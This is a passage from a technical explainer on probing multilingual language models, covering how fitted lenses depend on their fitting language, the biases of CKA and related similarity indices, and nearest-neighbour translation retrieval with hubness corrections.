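| English and German Jacobian | 80, 78, 50, 29 | 36, 63, 81, 80 |
| English and Chinese ridge map | 91, 94, 78, 24 | 11, 40, 60, 72 |
| **Ministral-3-8B, layers 22, 26, 28, 31** | | |
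| English and Chinese Jacobian, first pair | 100, 85, 66, 64 | 44, 78, 76, 66 |
| English and Chinese Jacobian, second pair | 100, 85, 70, 65 | 45, 76, 76, 69 |
| Two English Jacobian lenses | 8, 1, 1, 4 | 96, 98, 98, 99 |
| Two Chinese Jacobian lenses | 10, 6, 2, 5 | 84, 95, 99, 99 |

On Ministral, lenses fitted in different languages disagreed on 64% to 100% of prompts, while lenses fitted in the same language disagreed on 1% to 10%. Random variation in the choice of texts is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement between languages. On Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts. He et al. did not refit lenses within a language on Qwen, but tripling the texts to 300 per lens left the disagreement almost unchanged, so the two lenses do not seem to be converging.

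The German comparison, on 90 prompts, shows that the effect also occurs when both languages use the same script. He et al. excluded words that are related in English and German. The ridge map, a relative of the tuned lens, disagreed even more often than the Jacobian lens at three of the four layers, so the problem isn't specific to Jacobians.

The two lenses can disagree about the top token while returning words in the same language, so He and colleagues recorded the most common script across the layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, this script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. No such split appeared on control prompts whose answers were digits or names written the same way in both languages. The split was less frequent when each lens was fitted on 300 texts, so 39 may overstate how often it would occur with lenses fitted on the usual 1,000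 sequences. Checking this would take a lot of compute, since He and colleagues needed about 11 GPU-hours to fit one lens on 100 texts and estimate 110 for 1,000.

### Why the average takes on a language

An invented example shows how this can happen without any English or Chinese in the state. Let $c$ be the concept of a flower, with squared length 10, and let $e$ and $z$ be an English and a Chinese component, each with squared length 3, with all three at right angles to each other. The row for "flower" is $c + e$ and the row for 花 is $c + z$, so the unembedding matrix favours neither word. Suppose that the later layers respond to a push along $c$ by adding $e$ in English text and $z$ in Chinese text. The state is exactly $c$, and we ignore normalisation.

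| Text behind the matrix | Vector to decode | "flower" | 花 | English share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | $c + e$ | 13 | 10 | 95% |
| Chinese | $c + z$ | 10 | 13 | 5% |
| 90% English, 10% Chinese | $c + 0.9e + 0.1z$ | 12.7 | 10.3 | 92% |
| None (logit lens) | $c$ | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The concept has the same effect in both languages, so averaging preserves that effect in full. Averaging scales each language's own component by that language's share of the text, so a lens fitted on a mostly English corpus gives mostly English words.

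Fitting the lens on Chinese text does not solve the problem, because it can hide a real English step. If the state were $c + e$, and the later layers removed $e$ whenever the text was Chinese, a Chinese-fitted matrix would send $e$ to zero and the lens would again return 花. The tuned lens also skips ahead to the output, but for a different reason.

The theory of the lens is unsettled, but both existing accounts allow for its dependence on the fitting text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* argues that the matrix approximates a best linear fit over the data being averaged. Ostrow and colleagues dispute that argument because real hidden states aren't Gaussian, but in their account too, the choice of contexts determines which directions agree well enough across contexts to survive averaging.

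### What the two lenses have in common

Different top words can rest on the same underlying evidence. To look for it, He and colleagues used the shared features into which their method breaks the unembedding matrix. They write each token's row $w_v$ as the average row $\mu$, plus a weighted sum of a limited number of feature directions $d_i$, plus a remainder $\varepsilon_v$:

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + \varepsilon_v$$

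The weight $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the token's row, and most weights are zero. If $\tilde{h}$ is the state that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, feature $i$ contributes $z_{v,i}\,(\tilde{h} \cdot d_i)$ to the score of token $v$. The features come from the matrix and are the same for every lens, so we can compare which features account for the scores in different readings. In the earlier example, the same feature accounts for the scores of "London" in one reading and 伦敦 in the other.

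He et al. call the feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, the dominant feature. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts but had the same dominant feature on 75%. So on at least 26% of prompts, the lenses gave different top tokens but had the same dominant feature.

Where the words differed, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and in 60% to 61% on Ministral. Agreement was lowest at the earliest layer tested. In some of the remaining cases, the same features may have been present in a different order. He et al. compared the full lists of contributions by cosine similarity and found an average of 0.54 for the differing Qwen readings, which fell only to 0.44 after they removed both dominant features. Readings for different concepts from the same kind of task stayed below 0.10.

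However, the average similarity over all prompts and layers was only about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 between refits within a language on Ministral. So the fitting language affects both the final choice between two translations and how much each feature contributes. In an unknown share of cases, the two lenses may be decoding different content.

The dictionary is also biased toward English. He and colleagues fitted it without using the lens texts, but they used English Wikipedia passages to decide which rows to sample more often and which scores to reproduce most closely, so rows for Chinese tokens probably counted for less in the fit. Feature lists also vary between dictionaries, and a feature shared in one could be split across several in another, although a smaller dictionary for Ministral gave similar overall overlap.

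### What remains of the English reading

He and colleagues changed the language of the decoded words while keeping every hidden state fixed. An English word from a fitted lens therefore can't establish by itself that the model was computing in English at that layer, and 伦敦 can't establish by itself that it was computing in Chinese.

The result doesn't show that these models avoid English. The content of many readings also still holds, since both lenses gave the British capital before the model had named it. Gurnee and colleagues' swap still changed 大 to 长, whatever the vectors are called. Comparisons that use a single lens still provide some evidence, because if one matrix gives English words for some prompts and Chinese words for others, the states must differ in some way that affects the reading.

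If a lens fitted on Chinese text still returned English words from the middle layers, that would be much stronger evidence for an English step than Gurnee and colleagues' antonym example, because fitting on Chinese text would bias the lens against English words. Nobody has reported that test for Sonnet 4.5. On the open models, a reasonable minimum would be to fit one lens in each language, keep only the readings on which the lenses agree, and refit within each language to show how much of the disagreement is noise.

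The plain logit lens doesn't have this problem because it has no fitted matrix. The English that Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues found with it therefore can't have come from the fitting text. He and colleagues didn't include the logit lens in their comparison of fitting languages, but its matrix is the identity, which would be the same for every language.

The logit lens is not neutral, even though it isn't fitted on any text. Using the identity in place of the Jacobian assumes that later layers don't respond to the state, which is a poor assumption in the first half of a network. Every lens here also uses the same unembedding matrix, which was trained on the model's own mix of languages. In the example above, the logit lens gave a tie only because the two rows had equal components along the concept direction.

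## CKA and related similarity indices

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a single number for how similarly a model's representations arrange the same sentences in two languages. Unlike the lenses, it doesn't use the unembedding matrix. A CKA score can be evidence about whether languages share a common code, but it can't show that English, or any other language, is the pivot, because it doesn't identify a particular language.

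### From two sets of vectors to one number

Suppose a researcher runs *n* sentences through a model in English and the same *n* in French, and keeps one vector per sentence at some layer. The English vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$ and the French ones the rows of $Y$, with translations in the same row. Linear CKA, the usual version, then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average English vector from every English vector, and the average French vector from every French one. This removes anything that all the French sentences share, such as a constant component that marks the text as French.
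2. Take the dot product of every pair of English sentences, which gives a table $K = XX^\top$ with *n* rows and *n* columns. Do the same for French to get $L = YY^\top$.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large if sentences that are similar in English are also similar in French.
4. Divide by the size of the two tables, so that a table compared with itself scores 1.

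$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The second form computes the same number from dimension-by-dimension tables instead of sentence-by-sentence ones. Papers often call the sum in step 3 the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which differs from it only by a constant factor that cancels in CKA.

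For example, take three English sentences with the vectors (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are already centred. If the French vectors are the same three points turned by 90 degrees, doubled in size and moved far away, CKA is exactly 1. If the French vectors are instead (2, 0), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), so that the second number is three times as large, the tables are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & -2\\ -2 & 2 & 0\\ -2 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & -2\\ -2 & 10 & -8\\ -2 & -8 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

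The products add up to 72, the squares of $K$ to 40 and the squares of $L$ to 360, so CKA is 72 / √(40 × 360) = 0.6. Stretching one axis therefore changes CKA.

### Why a few directions decide the score

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Simon Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of principal components, the directions along which the sentences vary most. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the amount of variation along the $i$-th component of the English set, and let $u_X^i$ list the positions of the *n* sentences along it, scaled to length one. Then

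$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

The squared term is 1 when an English component and a French one arrange the sentences identically, and 0 when their arrangements are unrelated. CKA weights each pair by the product of the two variances, so components with large variance dominate.

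Suppose that in each language one direction has a variance of 100, half of the total, and a hundred others each have a variance of 1. If the two large directions match and all the others are unrelated, CKA is 10,000 / 10,100, or 0.99. If the hundred small directions match perfectly and the large ones are unrelated, CKA is 0.01. Rogue dimensions like those Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia 12B could therefore determine the score by themselves if they vary between sentences; centring removes any that are constant.

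In practice, a high CKA score can reflect similarity in only a few dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained from different random starting points and found that their representations were similar only along the largest principal components. In the layer just before the output, they shared about ten dimensions, one for each image class.

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

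Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted combination of the English dimensions and one of the French dimensions whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the sentences. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Averaging the squared correlations gives an index that is the formula above without the variances:

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\sum_j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2$$

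Here $p_1$ is the number of dimensions in the narrower set. Every direction counts equally, however little variance it explains. Two variants try to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the smallest principal components, often keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of one of the two sets.

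| Index | Unchanged by any invertible linear map | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | only if it keeps the same directions | yes | yes |
| PWCCA | no | no | yes |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes |

The next layer of a network could undo any invertible linear map, which is a reason for a similarity index to ignore such maps. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that an index that ignores all of them can't tell representations apart once they have at least as many dimensions as there are items. In the three-sentence example, a linear map can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA would give a perfect score to any three English sentences and any three French ones. The same happens with 1,000 sentences and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2 7B.

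They also argue that the variances carry information worth keeping. Networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent learns along these first.

Kornblith et al. (2019) compared the indices by training ten image networks with the same ten-layer design and testing whether each layer in one network was most similar to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the CCA family between 1.4% and 15.1%. This result made CKA the standard choice, but it comes from convolutional image networks. On transformers trained for translation, all the indices did reasonably well, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. Matching layers is also easier than determining whether two languages share a representation, because the correct match is known and only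 the ranking of the scores matters.

### A score of 0.80 from unrelated vectors

The standard estimate of CKA is too high when there are few sentences relative to dimensions. Let $X$ and $Y$ be filled with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, with *n* rows and *p* columns each. Each diagonal entry of the tables $K$ and $L$ compares a sentence with itself, and is about *p*. The other entries scatter around zero with a typical size of √*p*. In the sum of products, the off-diagonal entries cancel on average because their signs are unrelated, while the diagonal contributes about $np^2$. In the sum of a table's own squares, nothing cancels, so the off-diagonal entries add about $n^2p$:

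$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{p+n}$$

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a general approximation that also covers sets of different widths. For equal widths it reduces to $p/(p+n+1)$, which gives these values:

| Sentences | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions |
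|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Hidden states are not random numbers of equal variance, and for most models these values are too pessimistic. If the variances $\lambda_i$ differ, the same calculation gives roughly $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

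is the effective number of dimensions. It equals *p* if all directions vary equally and approaches 1 if one direction dominates. In the earlier example, with one large direction and a hundred small ones, γ is about 4, and the chance level for 1,000 sentences is below 0.01. The table therefore gives a ceiling for each width, and the actual chance level of a particular layer has to be measured.

The simplest way to measure how much of a CKA score comes from something other than the match between translations is to shuffle the French rows, so that no sentence is paired with its translation, and compute CKA again. Murphy and colleagues did this when comparing image networks with recordings of human brain activity. With magnetic recordings (MEG), standard CKA gave the same score for shuffled and paired data, so none of the score came from the match between images and responses.

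### Removing the bias

The inflation comes from the diagonal, where each sentence meets itself. An estimator by Song and colleagues, which Kornblith and colleagues later adopted for CKA, sets the diagonals of the uncentred tables to zero. Writing these tables as $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ and a column of ones as $\mathbf{1}$, it replaces the sum in step 3 with

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

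The first term compares the tables without their diagonals, and the other two account for centring. Using this expression in all three places in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which is near 0 for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. On the brain recordings, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data, random data and MEG, and small but positive for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI).

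Debiased CKA is still not strictly unbiased. The expression above is an unbiased estimate of HSIC, but CKA divides one such estimate by the square root of two others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance instead, which adds the two self-comparisons and subtracts twice the cross-comparison:

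$$\text{CKD}^2 = \langle k,k\rangle + \langle h,h\rangle - 2\langle k,h\rangle$$

Here $k$ and $h$ are the centred similarity functions that the tables $K$ and $L$ sample. For *M* items and sets of $N_X$ and $N_Y$ dimensions, let $\epsilon = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y$. They prove that the variance of their estimate is at most a constant times $\text{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2$. The bound doesn't grow with the complexity of the inputs, and it tightens as the two sets become more alike. If the number of dimensions stays fixed, adding items eventually stops improving the bound.

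Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA underestimates similarity when only a sample of the dimensions is observed, such as the neurons that an electrode happens to reach. For two identical 300-dimensional representations, each observed through 200 randomly chosen neurons, their formula predicts a score of about 0.40 instead of 1. A researcher can read every dimension of an open language model, so this matters mainly when someone subsamples dimensions to save computation. Having too few sentences is the more common problem. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images in vision models, while a version that gives weight only to close neighbours varied slightly more than that even with 30,000.

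### Single points, irrelevant dimensions and pooling

CKA also changes when a small subset of the points moves. According to Murphy and colleagues, a series of papers by Davari and colleagues shows that deliberate shifts of this kind can raise or lower the score without changing what the network does.

An invented example shows how much one outlier can change CKA. With 1,000 sentences, 100 dimensions of equal variance, and French vectors identical to the English ones, CKA is 1. Moving one French sentence ten times as far from the centre as a typical sentence lowers standard CKA to about 0.7. An outlier can also raise the score. If the two sets of vectors are unrelated, the chance level is 0.09, and moving one matching sentence far out in both languages raises the score to about 0.48. Debiased CKA is less affected in both cases because it excludes each sentence's comparison with itself, which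 is an outlier's largest entry in the similarity matrix. It gives about 0.9 in the first case and stays near zero in the second, but a cluster of several outliers would still affect it.

Dimensions unrelated to the shared content lower the CKA score. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks that solve a task differently from a reference network. They decided against using CKA as a penalty because a network could keep the old solution in a small part of its activity and fill the rest with irrelevant variation, which would push CKA arbitrarily close to 0.

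If English and French states share 100 dimensions exactly and each has 300 unrelated ones, all of equal variance, the true CKA is only 100/400 = 0.25, yet a classifier that uses only the shared dimensions would transfer perfectly from English to French. With few sentences, the unrelated dimensions raise the CKA expected by chance, so the standard estimate can be too high to show how much they lower the true value.

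The score also depends on how researchers turn a sentence into a vector. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, measured this on Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on only one language. They compared all 36 pairs among nine languages at the last layer, on four collections of parallel sentences. They used mean pooling, a weighted average that favours later tokens, and a comparison of individual words matched by an alignment program.

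| Vectors compared | Translations | Shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Position-weighted average | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Aligned words | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The same models can therefore look quite similar or not very similar, depending on the pooling. The chance level also varies, both with the pooling and between language pairs. At the middle layer, English scored 0.80 with Uzbek and 0.81 with Amharic, but the shuffled scores were 0.25 and 0.41. Without adjusting for chance, the two languages would look almost equally similar to English. A debiased estimate should be near zero after shuffling, so the shuffled scores also suggest that Zhou and colleagues used the standard estimator.

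### Monolingual and bilingual encoders

Researchers first applied CKA to multilingual models in work on BERT, a transformer encoder trained to predict masked words from the text on both sides. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained small BERT models with eight layers and 768 dimensions, some on one language (English, French, German, Russian or Chinese) and others on English and one other language. At every layer, they computed CKA between mean-pooled representations of English sentences and their translations, first using two monolingual models and then one bilingual model. As a lower bound, they ran the non-English sentences through an encoder with random weights.

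The bilingual models scored only slightly higher than the pairs of separate models, and both scored above the random encoder. The bilingual models' advantage shrank for more distant languages. In all cases, the first few layers were the most similar.

They then compared CKA with accuracy at retrieving translations. For each layer, they used 10,000 parallel sentences to fit a rotation that brought one monolingual model's vectors as close as possible to the other's, and counted how often the nearest vector to a sentence was its translation. Within each of four language pairs, this accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with CKA. This is good evidence that CKA detects a usable similarity in shape, but each correlation apparently rests on at most nine points, one for each layer and one for the embeddings. The result is also weak evidence about retrieval without the rotation, since CKA ignores how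 two sets of vectors are oriented.

The best layers differed in other tests on the same models. Higher layers did better than lower ones when Wu, Conneau and colleagues looked up word translations using averaged hidden states. Aligning the middle layers worked best when they transferred a parser or named-entity recogniser between languages. CKA on mean-pooled sentences predicted one kind of alignment well but would have pointed to the wrong layers for the other two.

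### First align, then predict

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) used CKA in *First Align, then Predict* to study multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They wanted to know why mBERT can learn a task from examples in one language and then do it in another.

Their main experiment erased what chosen layers had learned from Wikipedia by giving those layers random weights before training the model on a task. After training on English sentence parsing, a model with random layers 1 and 2 lost 0.96 points on English but an average of 15.77 points on other languages. With layers 11 and 12 random instead, English fell by only 0.09 points and the other languages rose by 1.00. Randomizing the early layers had little effect on texts from other domains, such as English literature, so their role seems specific to crossing between languages.

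In mBERT, the CKA similarity between mean-pooled representations of parallel English and Russian sentences rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined, both before and after fine-tuning. When Muller and colleagues gave the lower layers random weights, the similarity dropped. They concluded that mBERT's lower layers align languages and its upper layers then make predictions without regard to language.

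The decline after layer 5 doesn't quite fit the second half of that claim, since one might expect layers that disregard language to keep the two sets similar. Later layers may add language-specific variation that the task doesn't use, which would lower CKA without harming transfer.

Muller and colleagues also averaged CKA over layers and compared it with the difference between performance in the training language and in other languages. The rank correlations were 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for tagging parts of speech and 0.47 for recognising names. They interpret these as showing that higher similarity goes with better transfer, so they presumably subtracted same-language performance from cross-language performance. But related languages tend to have both higher CKA and better transfer, so the correlation could arise without one causing the other. The random-weights experiment is stronger evidence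 because it changes the layers directly. An earlier study had found no alignment in mBERT's layers, and the disagreement is not only about CKA.

### CKA on current models

Recent work uses CKA more to find the layers where languages align than to show that they align. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to choose a layer for removing a piece of knowledge in all languages at once. The method takes the last token's state for school chemistry questions in several languages, computes CKA for every pair of languages, and picks the layer with the highest average. This use is sensible because it needs only a ranking of layers, but a single school subject offers few questions. With 200 questions and 4,096 dimensions, random vectors can score up to 0.95, so differences between layers may reflect their effective number of dimensions more than how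 well languages align.

*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) introduces SoftCKA, which avoids pooling. SoftCKA compares every token in one language with every token in the other, and normalises these similarities by the similarities within each language. In models that use ordinary attention throughout, the score rises smoothly towards the middle layers and falls in the last ones.

SoftCKA measures something different from CKA. Its cross-language table depends on the distances between English and French tokens, so rotating only the French vectors would change the score. It therefore tests whether two languages occupy the same region of one model's space, which is closer to what most people mean by a common code. It couldn't compare two separate models without first aligning them.

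One can also check CKA against a measure with different limitations. For models that match texts with images, *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) uses both CKA and neuron overlap. It records the 64 most active neurons for each input and divides the number that two languages share by the number of distinct neurons across both lists. In MetaCLIP-2, this overlap was 0.229 between well-resourced languages and 0.160 when the comparison involved low-resource ones, or about 24 and 18 shared neurons out of 64. CKA ranked the groups in the same order, so the ranking holds whether or not the measure is sensitive to rotation, which changes which neurons are active but leaves CKA unchanged.

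### Interpreting a high score, a low score and a rise across layers

A high score, well above the score for shuffled sentences, supports the claim that the directions with the most variance arrange the sentences similarly in both languages. It doesn't show that the arrangement reflects meaning, because translations also tend to match in length, punctuation, numerals and names, and shuffling breaks these matches too. Zhou and colleagues describe their gap as isolating the semantic correspondence, which is too strong unless the shuffled sentences are also matched on such features. Shuffling only within groups of sentences of similar length would test whether length explains some of the gap.

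A high CKA score does not show that a multilingual model has merged its languages. The monolingual Goldfish models share no weights or training text, yet they reach 0.70 with mean pooling, and Zhou and colleagues found similar alignment among five larger monolingual models from different research groups. At the last layer of the Goldfish models, English scored higher with French (0.81) and German (0.82) than Chinese did with Arabic (0.64), so much of the similarity may come from what the languages and their texts have in common. To conclude from CKA that a multilingual model uses a common code, one would want it to score higher than comparable monolingual models. In the BERT experiments by Wu, Conneau and colleagues, the multilingual model scored only slightly higher.

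A low debiased CKA score shows that most of the variance is arranged differently in the two languages, but it is weak evidence against shared content. That content may occupy a few dimensions of modest variance, as in the example where two languages share 100 of 400 dimensions. Fitting a regression from one language to the other and then comparing sentences, or training a classifier on one language and testing it on the other, would help to find it.

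A rise in CKA across layers is the result papers most often cite to claim that models move from separate languages into a shared space. With the standard estimate, the chance level has to be checked at every layer. For 1,000 sentences, it would rise from 0.05 to 0.33 if the effective number of dimensions grew from 50 to 500, even if the languages aligned no better.

If the rise survives that check, the two arrangements become more similar with depth, but studies differ on where the similarity peaks. It peaked in the first few of eight layers in the encoders of Wu, Conneau and colleagues and at layer 5 of 12 in mBERT, and it stayed nearly flat in the Goldfish models. A peak in the middle layers could mean that the languages share a common code there. It could equally mean that those layers discard language-specific variation, such as word order and spelling, and leave each language with its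 own similarly shaped set of vectors. CKA gives the same score in both cases, so telling them apart requires a measure that compares a sentence directly with its translation.

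## Cross-lingual retrieval: finding a translation by its nearest neighbour

Cross-lingual retrieval compares each sentence directly with its translation, which CKA never does. For each of *n* English sentence vectors $u_i$, the test looks for the French vector $v_j$ with the highest cosine similarity, and the accuracy is the share of searches that end at the translation:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j \cos(u_i, v_j) = i\right]$$

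The same test works for single words. In *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) average a word's hidden states over all its contexts. They score the search by mean reciprocal rank, in which a translation ranked second counts 1/2 and one ranked fourth counts 1/4.

Retrieval requires the vectors for both languages to be in the same space. In the three-sentence CKA example, rotating the English vectors (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) by 90 degrees gives the French vectors (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) and leaves CKA at 1. But the French vector nearest to (2, 0) is (1, −1), which belongs to the third sentence. The other two English vectors are also nearest to the wrong French vectors, so retrieval accuracy is zero.

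Some studies average the cosine between translations at each layer instead of searching for the nearest neighbour, as Tamo and colleagues do with mean-pooled prompts. In LLaMA2 and BLOOM this average peaks around 0.8 in the middle layers, even between English and Arabic, and *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) interprets the peak as a shared concept space. An average cosine means little without the figure for unrelated sentences, and punctuation alone can raise it. The LLaMA2 prompts usually ended in a colon, which was its own token, and this made the early layers look similar across languages, except in Japanese and Chinese, which use a different colon. Retrieval avoids the problem of a high baseline because the translation has to be closer than the other candidates.

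### What the score depends on

Retrieval accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, even if the vectors are equally good. Suppose each wrong French sentence has a 0.1% chance of being closer to the query than the translation is, independently of the others. The nearest neighbour is then the translation 91% of the time with 100 candidates, 37% with 1,000, and only 5% with 3,000. Comparing accuracy between two studies therefore means little unless they searched collections of similar size.

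Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, use 100 sentences per language and make up for the small number by searching in both directions. With $c_{ij}$ for the cosine between sentence *i* in one language and sentence *j* in English, their score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij}, c_{ji}\}\right)$$

A sentence counts only if its correct pairing scores higher than 198 wrong ones, so random similarities would succeed one time in 199. They calculate that the probability of reaching at least 5% by chance is 0.00016. Chance therefore can't explain a high score, but 100 sentences on unrelated subjects may still be an easy test.

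The difficulty of a retrieval test depends on how similar the wrong candidates are to the right one, as well as on how many there are. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) took short stories with two possible endings and tested whether each Hindi version was closer to its English translation than to the English version with the other ending. The wrong candidate is very similar to the right one, which makes the test hard, but there are so few wrong candidates that random similarities would pass at least one time in six. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of the Hindi stories passed. When they also required translations to be more similar to each other than the two versions of a story in the same language, the share fell to 64.9%.

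Pooling changes the score too. To give early tokens less influence than mean pooling does, Kargaran and colleagues tried the last token alone and an average in which token *t* of *T* has the weight

$$w_t = \frac{t}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}k}$$

In a four-token sentence, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The weighted average, combined with averaging the scores over layers, agreed best with the models' results on multilingual benchmarks.

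### Hubs

In a space with many dimensions, a few vectors, called hubs, are often the nearest neighbour of a large share of the others. If a French sentence's vector is a hub, the search returns that sentence for many English sentences instead of their translations, and accuracy falls even where the translations' vectors are close to the English ones.

Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) penalises vectors that are close to everything. Let $r_F(u)$ be the average cosine between an English vector $u$ and its *K* nearest French vectors, and $r_E(v)$ the average cosine between a French vector $v$ and its *K* nearest English ones. Then

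$$\text{CSLS}(u,v) = 2\cos(u,v) - r_F(u) - r_E(v)$$

Margin scoring uses the same two averages but divides by them:

$$\text{margin}(u,v) = \frac{\cos(u,v)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_F(u) + r_E(v)\right)}$$

Suppose "flower" has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with "fleur" and 0.75 with "chose" ("thing"), which is a hub. Let $r_F$ be 0.60 for "flower", and $r_E$ be 0.55 for "fleur" and 0.74 for "chose".

| Candidate for "flower" | Cosine | CSLS | Margin |
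|---|---|---|---|
| "fleur" | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| "chose" | 0.75 | 0.16 | 1.12 |

Both corrections pick "fleur". In CSLS, $r_F(u)$ is the same for every French candidate, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first for a given English word. It matters when a researcher compares pairs from different searches, for example to keep all pairs above a threshold.

A corrected score supports a weaker claim than a raw one. It shows that "fleur" is closer to "flower" than one would expect from how close "fleur" is to English words in general, but "chose" is still the nearest vector to "flower" in the space itself.

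A simpler remedy is to keep only pairs in which each item is the other's nearest neighbour. This is useful for finding translations in two collections that nobody has paired up. If 60 English sentences all have the same French hub as their nearest neighbour, the hub's own nearest neighbour is only one of them, so the filter lets through at most one of the 60 pairs. The cost is that it also discards every true translation that a hub has displaced. (The mutual kNN score has a similar name but compares lists of neighbours within each language.)

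Kargaran and colleagues build this condition into their score, which prevents a hub from producing many false matches. They argue that the score avoids hubness because the absolute cosines no longer matter, but a hub can still rank above the correct translation for many sentences and lower the score. A low score for a language may therefore come from a handful of hubs rather than from poor alignment throughout.

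### The language offset

One source of hubs is easy to remove. Write each English vector as the average English vector plus a remainder, $u_i = a + s_i$, and each French vector in the same way as $v_j = b + t_j$. The dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine, has four terms:

$$u_i \cdot v_j = a\cdot b + s_i\cdot b + a\cdot t_j + s_i\cdot t_j$$

The dot product of an English sentence vector $a+s_i$ and a French one $b+t_j$, where $a$ and $b$ are the language averages, has four terms. For a given English sentence, $a\cdot b$ and $s_i\cdot b$ are the same for every French candidate, so they don't affect the ranking. The term $s_i\cdot t_j$ compares what the two sentences contain beyond their languages' averages. But $a\cdot t_j$ depends only on the French candidate, so it changes that candidate's score by the same amount for every English sentence. If a French sentence gets 5 from $a\cdot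 t_j$ and 0 from $s_i\cdot t_j$, it ranks above the true translation in every search where the translation gets 0 and 4. Centring each language, as in the first step of CKA, leaves only $s_i\cdot t_j$.

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, tested the idea on mBERT, an encoder that Muller and colleagues later studied with CKA. They took 5,000 English sentences and their German translations, subtracted each English vector from its German counterpart, and added the average difference to every English vector. In all but the bottom layers, the nearest German vector by straight-line distance was the correct translation more than half the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time. English with Russian and Hindi with Urdu gave similar curves. They used translations to compute the shift, but the average difference between pairs equals the difference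 between the two languages' averages, so any large sample of comparable text in each language would do nearly as well.

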